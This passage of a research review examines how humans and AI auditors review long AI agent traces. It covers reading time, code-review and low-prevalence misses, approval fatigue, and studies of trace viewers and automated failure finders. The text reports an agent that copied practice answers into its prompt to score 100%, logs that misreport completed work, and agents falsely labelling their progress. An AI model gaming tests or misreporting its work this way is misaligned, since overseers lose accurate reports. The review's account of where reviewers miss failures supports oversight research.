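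The percentages also count every span, and most spans had no error. Across the whole collection, 575 of 1,987 spans (29%) contained at least one. If the reviewed traces were typical, about 330 of their 1,141 spans had errors. The researchers changed about 62 spans. If all the changes were to spans with errors, the researchers changed nearly one in five of those spans. That rate fits better with the only moderate agreement among the students who searched traces independently for Qi and colleagues.

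### The reading arithmetic

The annotators can't have read these traces word for word in 40 minutes, because the raw files average about 287,000 tokens for GAIA and 617,000 for SWE-bench.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. With 75 words to 100 tokens, the reading time is:

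hours = (tokens × 0.75) / (238 × 60)

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected failed web searches whose traces average about 65,000 tokens. A trace of that length contains about 48,750 words and takes about 3.4 hours to read at 238 words per minute. A fast reader at 300 words per minute would need 2.7 hours, and a slow one at 175 would need 4.6.

| Length of trace | Words | Reading, at 238 words per minute | Scanning, at 650 words per minute |
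|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 tokens | 48,750 | 3.4 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 1 million tokens | 750,000 | 53 hours | 19 hours |
| 13 million tokens (the paper-writing run with 79 sub-agents) | 9.75 million | 683 hours | 250 hours |

Reading a million tokens would therefore take more than a working week without interruption, and reading the paper-writing run would take about 17 weeks. The scanning speed is an older estimate by the reading researcher Carver for people looking for particular words, not trying to follow the text.

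These figures are rough because reading studies use ordinary prose, while traces also contain code, file listings and error messages. A reviewer can safely skip some of this, such as repeated copies of the same file. The raw TRAIL files probably contain a lot of repetition too, because each model call includes the conversation so far. But even a tenth of an average SWE-bench file would take more than three hours to read, so the annotators must have skimmed or skipped much of the text.

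Almost any reviewer of long traces will have to do the same. Sampling the runs reduces the number of traces to read, but each one still takes just as long.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find* describes a research review which found that people understand a text less well when they spend less time on it. Skimming also makes an auditor more likely to miss some failures than others. Someone who skims the 40-step run for words like "error" and "failed" will probably stop at step 31, where one test fails, but not at step 6, where the agent writes "before the end date" in an ordinary sentence. A run in which the agent wrote all its own tests might contain no explicit report of failure for a skimmer to find.

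### What code reviewers miss

Code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they go into a shared program, resembles auditing in that the reviewer doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. Without telling the participants, they had planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. About half the participants saw the two files with bugs in the opposite order.

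One of the bugs closely resembles the mistake in the 40-step run. A comment in the code said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code below it tested for levels *above* 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The odds of finding the bug were 64% lower when the file came last.

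The second bug was a missing `break` statement, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for one country. When it appeared first, 26 of 50 people found it, compared with 24 of 56 when it appeared last. That difference could easily be chance, so position may not have mattered for this bug, although it mattered a lot for the first bug.

Overall, 30 of the 106 participants found neither bug in a change of roughly 250 lines. Most participants believed that the position of the bugs had not affected them. If reviewers can't tell when their attention has slipped, asking them whether they read carefully is a weak check.

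The experiment also gives a rough pace of 8 to 11 seconds per line. The first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, and the two files with bugs had about 45 lines each. At this pace, a 5,000-line trace would take 11 to 16 hours. The true pace was probably faster, because a file can be on screen while nobody is reading it, and Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who finished in under ten minutes without leaving a comment. Still, the experiment suggests that careful reading of code is slower than the figure for prose implies.

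### Longer changes

Records of real reviews also support this, but less clearly. Fregnan and colleagues studied 219,476 sets of changes from 138 Java projects and found that files shown later in a review received fewer comments, even after controlling for factors such as the number of changed lines.

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 sets of changes from 182 projects. They found that 56.7% of files in first position later appeared in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. Each extra file in a change was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file would receive a comment, which compounds to about 60% lower odds over ten extra files (0.913^10 ≈ 0.40).

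The dilution of comments is more convincing than the difference in later bug fixes, which is small. Only changes with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so a file's position partly reflects the size of the change. A file can also appear in a bug fix for reasons unrelated to the original review.

Changes of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, perhaps because very small changes give a reviewer too little context. Files with more review comments were no less likely to need a fix later. Reviewers may comment more on the files that are hardest to get right, so this doesn't show that reviewing is useless, but it does mean that the number of comments a reviewer leaves on a trace is a poor measure of how well they have read it.

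It is unclear how much of this carries over to traces. The files in a code change are listed in a mostly arbitrary, alphabetical order, and a reviewer can start with any of them. The late steps of a trace make sense only in light of the early ones, so a reviewer who starts in the middle will find it harder to follow. A trace is also much longer than five files, which probably makes the decline in attention worse.

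A reader's declining attention does more harm in some types of run than in others. In the coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the deciding mistake usually came early, when a reader is still fresh. Liang and colleagues found 46% of the critical errors in the final third of their search runs. Even when the mistake comes early, the evidence that exposes it may come late, like the failed test at step 31.

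### Rare failures are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage scans for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Researchers have since found the same effect with letters, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. Training doesn't remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and US airport screeners among those affected.

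*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes. It used two measures from signal detection theory. H is the share of targets a person reports, and F is the share of target-free images in which they wrongly report one. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero.

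- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F), how well the person can tell the two kinds of image apart.
- Criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)), how reluctant the person is to report a target.

When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) showed no reliable change.

Suppose an auditor catches 93% of failures and wrongly flags 7% of sound runs, in a collection where half the runs have failed. Sensitivity is then 2.95 and the criterion is 0. If failures become rare and the criterion rises to 0.95 with the same sensitivity, the auditor will catch 70% of failures and wrongly flag 0.8% of sound runs. Here is what each criterion would mean for 1,000 runs with 20 failures:

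| Criterion | Failures missed | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 69 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

An auditor who becomes more reluctant to flag failures makes far fewer mistakes, so the shift is reasonable if the goal is to be right as often as possible. It is harmful only if missing a failure is much worse than raising a false alarm, which is usually the case when the failure is a deleted database or a faked result.

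Testing reviewers on a set with many failures overstates how precise they would be where failures are rare, because false alarms make up a larger share of flagged traces when there are fewer failures to find. It may also overstate human reviewers' recall, because people behave differently when they expect to find something.

The effect might be smaller for auditors than in the laboratory. In many experiments, people are told after each image whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback enlarges the effect, and auditors seldom get it. In a few tasks, including one on road hazards, the effect disappeared without feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign that journals were more likely to publish striking results.

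When people sort items into categories without feedback, they can broaden a category as examples of it become rarer, and start to include milder cases. An auditor might similarly begin to flag odd but harmless steps after a long stretch of sound runs.

Searching an image also differs from reading a trace. An image search usually takes seconds, and the person knows what the target looks like, whereas an auditor reads for hours and may be looking for any kind of failure. The longer task could lead to more misses, since the mind has more time to drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones. That doesn't quite fit with a change of criterion being the only cause,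 though both could contribute.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, such as having two people search together or forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also produced more false alarms.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

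Review takes hours, and failures are rare. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" as well, because working with agents slowly damages the abilities that oversight needs.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The user of an agent has to get their own work done and supervise the agent at the same time.
2. The agent produces more text than the user can follow, and keeps asking for permission to act.
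3. The user gets into the habit of approving requests without studying them, which people in the field call approval fatigue.
4. Because the agent now does the work, the user gets less practice at it and gradually loses the skill to judge whether it was done well.
5. If developers train later models on these approvals, the models may learn to produce whatever a tired person accepts, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

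The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4, and the evidence for them is mixed. For approval fatigue, the paper cites a post by Anthropic about its coding agent, a working paper on attacks against agents, an anonymous website and a 2013 study of people supervising several drones. Only the drone study is clearly about people doing supervisory work, and it was about boredom and distraction, which is a different problem from having too many requests.

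According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. In the same consultation, Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. These companies sell agents and can see how their customers behave, so their reports deserve some weight, but they also have a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions.

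*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) goes further and argues that sending more actions to a person for review can make a system less safe, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. This is plausible, but it is based on a model of a tiring reviewer, not a study of people. We can't learn from it whether extra requests start to make the system less safe at 20 a day or at 500.

As evidence of skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. The colonoscopy study is relevant because it concerns experienced professionals in a real job, although an observational study can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. The essay study is much less relevant, because lower brain connectivity while someone writes with help doesn't show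 that they have become worse at spotting errors.

In a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, experienced developers who used coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer who assumed this would have accepted the sales report at step 30 of the 40-step run, when the agent's own tests had passed. The study shows that people take shortcuts, but not that the shortcuts get worse the longer people supervise agents.

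### The case for the other side

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust.

This reply applies better to live approval than to auditing. Someone who reads a trace after the run has ended is again judging a document. They can take a break, reread a step, or pass part of the trace to a colleague, because no agent is waiting for an answer. Much of the fatigue at issue comes from interruptions and time pressure, and an organisation can largely remove both from an audit.

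The argument about skill is also weaker for auditors. Doctors and essay writers may lose skill because the AI does a task they used to do, but a person who reads traces all day is practising the skill an auditor needs and may well get better at it. They could still lose skill in the underlying work, such as programming or accounting, if agents now do all of it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular practice without AI for this reason, which seems a sensible precaution even though the evidence is thin.

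Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, and that people are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it first. The TRAIL checkers may also have been influenced this way, because each of them saw the existing label.

Quick approval is not always a bad sign. A reviewer should object less often as an agent becomes more reliable, and from the outside this looks the same as fatigue. A clean record doesn't show which is happening because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, scrutiny can fail long before any failure gets through.

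One way to tell the two apart is to plant known errors among the agent's outputs and see whether the reviewer catches them, as airports do with images of fake weapons. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest a break, a change of task or retraining for people who miss too many. But planted errors may measure attention better than they improve it. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers detected no more cancers when planted cases were added than when two people read each scan.

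## Which interfaces have helped people understand agent runs?

What a reviewer notices depends partly on how the trace is presented. A raw trace is usually shown as a long text file or in a scrolling terminal window. Researchers have recently built many viewers that summarise, colour or rearrange traces, and have tested several on people.

People with one of these viewers usually found specific information faster, and in one small experiment they also found more bugs. But in the only experiment focused on judging whether an agent's answer was right, a new interface did not help people catch more wrong answers.

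### Code changes and one-sentence summaries

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for coding agents that displays a run like a chat app with two columns, one for messages between the harness and the model and one for messages between the harness and its tools. A language model summarizes in one sentence what each message adds to the previous one, and the reader can click to see the full text. A side panel lists the changes to the project's files after each tool call as "diffs", which mark the lines the agent added and removed.

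Twelve computer science students and PhD candidates took part. Six used AgentStepper, and six read the console output and log files in an ordinary code editor.

The first task tested general comprehension. Participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent added a feature to a personal finance program and then got stuck repeating the same edit. The questions ranged from the agent's goal to the software packages it installed. The median score was 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the logs, so the tool made almost no difference. In both groups, people who already knew about language-model agents tended to score higher.

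The other two tasks each involved a run that had failed because of a bug in the harness. Participants had 12 minutes per run to identify the bug. Those with AgentStepper succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and those with logs in 2 of 12. (Hutter and Pradel left out one AgentStepper user who had worked with these agents before.)

In one of the bugs, the agent was trying to repair a Java library, and its editing tool reported success even though the edit never reached the files. The log shows only the success message, but AgentStepper users can also see that the code did not change.

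Hutter and Pradel credit the diffs and the one-sentence summaries for the better results. The diffs provide information that is very hard to get from the logs, and the summaries let people find the relevant part of a run without reading long messages. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared the whole tool with plain logs, so it can't show how much each feature contributed. Participants worked with recorded runs, so the debugger's ability to pause an agent and edit its messages probably had little effect on the results.

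The difference could also be due to chance. Hutter and Pradel report it as statistically significant for both bugs, but Fisher's exact test, which is suited to counts this small, gives p = 0.24 for each bug and 0.07 for the two combined. Even the combined result overstates the evidence, because it counts two attempts by the same person as independent.

AgentStepper would help less with the 40-step run. A summary of step 6 might include only the fact that the agent read the specification, and omit the misreading. The diffs would show the comparison that drops the last day, but nothing would mark it as wrong.

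### Faster answers to specific questions

Two other viewers made people faster and more accurate. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that shows reasoning, tool requests and tool results as visually distinct items. Separate tabs show how the agent spent its time, which files it wrote and which commands it ran. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and about another in the Hermes Dashboard, the agent's standard viewer.

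Participants averaged 90 seconds per question and 93% accuracy with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. Both differences were statistically significant, although a low score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for some of the accuracy gap. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about the files the agent had produced (74 seconds) and how it had spent its time (59 seconds).

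For most of these questions, people had to look something up, and the quiz included directions to the relevant information. One of the runs would have been a good test of auditing. The agent was supposed to write a prompt for answering medical questions, but it broke its instructions by copying the answers to its practice questions into the prompt. The prompt then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. This would have been much harder to find without a question that pointed towards it.

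*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei et al., 2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a run as a flowchart. Icons show the type of each action, larger symbols mark slower steps, and failed actions appear in red. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about part of a real session, using VibeTrace for five and plain terminal output for the other five. With VibeTrace, they answered 95% of questions correctly and took an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with terminal output.

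Some of these questions were about where an error was or what had caused it, so answering them took more than looking things up. But auditors have to work out for themselves what to look for and what the possible answers are, and multiple-choice questions supply both.

One VibeTrace user, working on their own project, asked an agent to compare two designs and present the results as a web page. The flowchart showed three actions in red. The first was a web search that had hit a usage limit, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two were red because the agent had no tool for writing files, so it never produced the page. The red marks drew attention to the right part of the run, but the user still had to work out which ones mattered and relied on the agent's closing summary for the explanation.

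Red marks also depend on a tool reporting an error. In the 40-step run, the failed test at step 31 might turn red, but the misreading at step 6 would not, and neither would an edit that the tool wrongly reported as successful.

### Summaries in layers

For a long run, an overview with one sentence per message is still too long. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows a run at three levels of detail. The top level shows the agents' successive plans and whether each part was completed, failed or never started. The middle level lists the steps the agents took to carry out one part of a plan, and the bottom level contains the original log. A reader can click from a failed part of a plan down to the related log entries.

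Twelve people who had built multi-agent systems each diagnosed two failed runs by Magentic-One, the team of agents that also produced some of the Who&When traces. They had 20 minutes per run and used DiLLS for one and a chronological log for the other. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. DiLLS especially helped them notice unsuitable plans and skipped actions, which a reader of the log can spot only by comparing distant parts of it.

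These are counts of the failures people reported, whether or not the reports were correct. Sheng and colleagues had no ground truth for the diagnoses, though they asked participants to give evidence for each one. Participants were also more confident with DiLLS (4.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.42), but we can't tell whether the added confidence was justified.

People also agreed more about failures when they used DiLLS. Three people examined each run with each tool. Of the failures that anyone reported with DiLLS, 58% were reported by all three, compared with 20% with the log. They may have understood the runs better with DiLLS. But DiLLS also labels parts of a plan as failed, so they may have repeated the same labels, as annotators may repeat a shared AI draft.

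Some of the labels come from the agents' own assessments of their progress, which can be wrong. One participant saw that the agents had marked a revised plan as making progress, although they had found the same article as before and again failed to extract the information. She checked the log and concluded that the agents were not taking their earlier attempts into account. The label was useful because she doubted it and could easily reach the evidence, but a reviewer in a hurry might have accepted it.

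### Editing a message and running again

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets people experiment on a team of agents much as programmers do on a program. The tool saves the agents' state before each message, so the user can return to an earlier message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there. A diagram shows where each new attempt branches off.

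In the first part of the study, six people looked for errors in two failed Magentic-One runs. They knew the correct answers and had 15 minutes per run. They used AGDebugger for one run and, for the other, a version without the diagram or the ability to go back. They described the errors equally well with both versions, but five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages.

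Participants spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before they tried their first edit. The logs were short, at 6,368 and 7,230 words, but each would still take about half an hour to read at an average pace. Editing did not reduce the time spent reading.

Eight other people then received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. Only two succeeded, both by editing an early message. One run had failed to find a baseball statistic, and the person who corrected it instructed the agents to sort a table before reading from it.

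The others had problems that an auditor would also face. Some asked the web-browsing agent to visit three sites, not knowing that it could handle only one task per instruction. Many couldn't tell whether an edit had changed anything, because the agents might have behaved differently on a second attempt even without it. AGDebugger also restores a web page only approximately, and it can't take back an email that an agent has sent.

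Participants still rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5. They may well be right that it helped them understand the agents, but the study did not measure whether it did. Editing and rerunning seem most useful for checking a suspicion the reviewer already has.

### Was the answer right?

The closest of these experiments to an audit is in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

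The first study used the agent's standard trace, which lists its actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price because it could not find one, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log.

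The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with an explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each kind, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake, because the overall plan may be sound even when one step is wrong.

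The third study added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser.

| | Standard trace | Trace with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
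| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers wrongly rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second and third rows follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Recall was 54% with each interface, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. The time saving could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is barely statistically significant, but it is worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to check again.

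The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. In the 40-step run, such a checklist could show a tick next to "includes all orders up to the end date". A list of requirements would probably help more if something other than the agent, such as a test or a second person, decided which ones it had met.

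Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. It also means that the 54% reflects both reading and browsing. Even with a browser, participants missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

### Tools that people liked

Two other evaluations measured only users' opinions. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh et al., 2025) tested a tool that combines a flowchart of the agents' work, a place to comment on their output, and an AI judge that scores each result and gives reasons. Eight colleagues used it to try to improve two badly configured teams of agents, one that designed a web page and one that wrote part of an academic paper. They rated the tool higher on understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction than a combination of raw logs and a commercial dashboard.

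Participants in Wang and colleagues' study liked the flowchart best. Several valued the AI judge for pointing to the agent responsible for a failure, and some copied its reasons into their new instructions. One found the judge "sometimes even more thorough than my own" assessment. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the judge blamed the right agent or whether people fixed more problems, and they leave such measures to future work.

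TraceView is a tool for examining runs in which an agent repairs a program. It links each thought, action and result in a graph, with labels that describe how they are related, such as whether the agent misinterpreted a test result. In *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), five researchers tried the tool and completed a survey. Their median rating was 5 out of 5 for the statement that it was more efficient than raw logs, but they did not do a comparison task with logs. One gave the lowest possible rating for whether the graph was understandable without guessing. Participants also asked for short summaries in place of labels such as "T0" and "A0".

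These opinions are poor evidence that a viewer makes people more accurate. AGDebugger's users preferred the full tool although it did not improve their descriptions of errors, and the linked checklist made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers. The opinions are still useful, because people won't keep using a viewer they find confusing.

### Features that recur

| Study and tool | People | What the researchers measured | What participants reported |
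|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and Pradel, AgentStepper | 12 | Comprehension about the same; more bugs identified | Frustration of 2.4 instead of 5.4 out of 7 |
| Yan and colleagues, VibeTrace | 20 | Faster and more accurate answers | Good usability, in a separate study of 8 people |
| Zhao and colleagues, AgentGUI | 8 | Faster and more accurate answers | Less effort and frustration |
| Sheng and colleagues, DiLLS | 12 | More failures reported, correctness unknown | More confidence, less effort |
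| Epperson and colleagues, AGDebugger | 6 and 8 | Error descriptions equally good; 2 of 8 runs steered to the right answer | Strong preference for editing messages |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, linked checklist | 12 | Same share of wrong answers caught | More confidence, even when wrong |

The tools with the best measured results all let people start from a compact view and open the details behind it. The compact view consists of sentences in AgentStepper, a flowchart in VibeTrace and tabs in AgentGUI. The linked checklist has the same structure but did not improve recall, so an overview with links is not enough by itself. Such an overview probably helps most when the reader already has a question.

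AgentStepper and AgentGUI also show the files an agent produced or changed separately from what the agent wrote about them. This feature has the clearest rationale, because it lets a reviewer notice when the agent's message disagrees with the actual result. The measurements fit this rationale, since one of the two bugs in AgentStepper's evaluation was such a disagreement, and AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about output files.

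Several tools visually separate types of events or mark the ones that failed. This makes a trace easier to scan but can't reveal a mistake that produced no error. The case for AI-written explanations is less clear. In a study of 20 people, *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) found that structured explanations, which combined a diagram of the run with a written account and suggested fixes, outperformed both raw traces and ordinary explanations by a GPT model. But the system classified only 82% of failures correctly, so some of its explanations would be based on a wrong diagnosis.

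Other features remain largely untested. *Agent ATO* (2026) displays repeated runs of the same task as timelines for comparison, which could help a reviewer see where a failed run departed from a successful one, but its evidence is two case studies. None of the experiments above tested a viewer that answers "why" questions about a trace, as the Whyline does for programs, although some participants in the checklist study asked for a way to question the agent.

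### Short traces and known failures

All of these experiments were small and were run by the people who built the tools. Most participants were students, researchers or employees of the company that developed the tool, and most sessions lasted about an hour. A few more or fewer successes would change several of the results. The experiments can't show whether a tool still helps after a month of daily use, when people know it better but may have learned to skim its summaries.

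Participants usually knew that something had gone wrong. They had a failed run to explain, the correct answer to compare it with, or a specific question. The checklist study is the main exception, but half of its answers were wrong, far more than an auditor would usually expect. Its interface also did the least to help people find errors.

The traces in these experiments were far shorter than many that agents now produce. AGDebugger's logs had about 7,000 words, AgentGUI's runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes, and VibeTrace's participants saw only parts of sessions. None of the experiments tested tools for searching large collections of traces, such as Transect, Inspect Scout and Docent.

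A feature that works on a short trace can become impractical on a long one. AgentStepper writes about four sentences for each tool call, one each for the prompt, the model's response, the call and its result. In the paper-writing run with 79 sub-agents, the lead agent alone made 554 tool calls, which would produce about 2,200 sentences. At 20 words each, they would take around three hours to read and would not cover the sub-agents' work. A reviewer of such a run would need summaries of the summaries, as in DiLLS, and would depend on a language model to decide which steps to leave out.

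## How well do AI models find failures in traces, and how many false alarms do they raise?

In recent tests, AI models that audited traces caught nearly all of the runs in which an agent had cheated on its task. They were worse at finding where an ordinary failed run went wrong. The best methods matched the human label in about a quarter to a half of runs, depending on the collection of traces. AI auditors also flag some sound runs, and where bad runs are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the real cases.

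### Three ways of asking

When Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When in 2025, they tried three ways of asking a model to find the decisive error:

- All at once: the model reads the task and the whole trace, then names the responsible agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and decides whether it contains a mistake. The search ends at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model reads the whole trace and decides which half contains the mistake. It then gets only that half and chooses again, until one step is left.

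On the 40-step run, a binary search takes five or six questions. But the failed test is at step 31, so the model could easily choose the second half first and then never return to the misreading at step 6.

The step-by-step method can't recover from a false alarm. If a model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and the decisive error is at step 50, the model has only an 8% chance (0.95^49) of getting through the 49 sound steps before it without a false alarm. A model that reads the whole trace at once avoids both problems but has to keep track of a very long text.

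### Scores on Who&When

In 2025, the best scores on Who&When were 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the decisive step. On the longer runs by Magentic-One, the best method found the decisive step in 8.8% of cases.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the three methods on the same 184 runs with newer models. It also tested a new method, DeFA, which works somewhat like slicing. A model first maps which earlier results each step used. It then picks out steps that may have broken the task's requirements, follows their consequences through the run, and chooses the step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

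In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. Another compared the two rankings at step 16 but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth on the list, so the team answered five instead of six at step 19. DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the error, which matched the human label.

The table gives the results with GLM-5.2, the model with which DeFA did best.

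| Method | Responsible agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

Across the three models that Deng and colleagues used, the 2025 methods found the exact step in 15% to 38% of runs. So better models seem to explain part of the improvement since 2025, and DeFA's method much of the rest. The comparison is rough because the 2025 scores average tests where the model had the correct answer to the task and tests where it didn't.

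In 29% of runs, the model that read the whole trace at once chose a step right next to the labelled one. It may have miscounted the steps, or picked the message that passed the mistake on. A near miss is almost as useful as an exact match to a reviewer who will read the surrounding steps anyway. The scores for "within three steps" are less impressive than they look because they allow a window of seven steps, and most of these runs have ten steps or fewer.

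Ma and colleagues judged about half of the labels they re-examined to be uncertain, so even a perfect reader of traces would probably score below 100%.

Models do far better on planted errors, which may be easier to spot. On 300 runs from Who&When Pro, GLM-5.2 found the planted step in 70% of runs when it read the whole trace at once, and in 80% with DeFA. But DeFA identified the right type of error in at most 41% of these runs.

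### Longer, more realistic runs

TRAIL (Deshpande et al., 2025) is a harder test, in which models must list every error in a trace, with its location and type. Its 148 traces contain 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on getting both location and type right. Some traces exceeded the models' input limits, so that score partly reflects those limits.

In 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested how well six leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could find the first mistake in traces that were mostly longer than those in Who&When. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software repairs and 32.3% on terminal tasks, and accuracy fell as the traces got longer. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

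Vague labels can't explain much of this, because the human annotators agreed well on where the first mistake was, so most of these runs had an answer that a careful reader could find. The models also had trouble judging whether a run had failed at all. Some flagged too many successful runs, and others missed real failures.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on labelled runs. It found the first mistake more often than the six leading models did, and it also worked on runs from bioinformatics, a field it was not trained on. Some of this advantage may come from learning how these annotators decide what counts as a mistake.

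However, Scout also did well on a test that doesn't depend on the labels, in which it picked the best of an agent's several attempts at a task. This raised success on terminal tasks from 82% to 90%, but on software repairs and bioinformatics by only two to three percentage points. Newer general-purpose models would probably beat the six that Rahman and colleagues tested, but Scout's results suggest that training on labelled traces helps more than size alone.

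### Auditing failed web searches

Liang and colleagues tested AI auditors on 1,243 failed web searches, whose traces averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. Each auditor was told the final answer was wrong, but didn't have the right answer and couldn't search the web. It had to name the critical step, choose one of six causes and propose a repair.

Liang and colleagues' tool, SearchAuditor, has a model audit each trace in three ways. In one audit, the model reads the trace without a set procedure. In another, it works backwards from each requirement in the question to find where the agent stopped checking it. In the third, it makes a short plan for answering the question and reads forwards to find where the agent first went wrong. The model then settles any disagreement between the audits by looking at the original messages. When they replaced this last stage with a vote, accuracy fell by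 almost five percentage points.

The table gives the results with GPT-5.5. Liang and colleagues measured time and reading on a sample of 100 traces.

| Method | Exact critical step | Text read per trace | Time per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 38.3% | 69,000 tokens | 39 seconds |
| Step by step | 31.3% | 859,000 tokens | 326 seconds |
| Binary search | 39.0% | 203,000 tokens | 133 seconds |
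| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 276,000 tokens | 214 seconds |

The annotators also marked a small range of acceptable steps around each critical step, and SearchAuditor picked a step within that range in 58.7% of runs. It identified the right cause in 54.8%, and got both the step and the cause right in 38%. This accuracy is modest, but the tool takes less than four minutes on a trace that would take a person more than three hours to read.

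Liang and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses were useful. They restarted failed runs by the model Kimi-K2.6 from the step the auditor had blamed and added the auditor's advice. SearchAuditor's advice fixed 17% of these runs, compared with 9% when the agent started over. Advice from a model that had read the trace once fixed only 4%. Restarting from a poor diagnosis was less effective than starting over, probably because the agent kept the earlier reasoning that had misled it.

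### When a model suggests the labels

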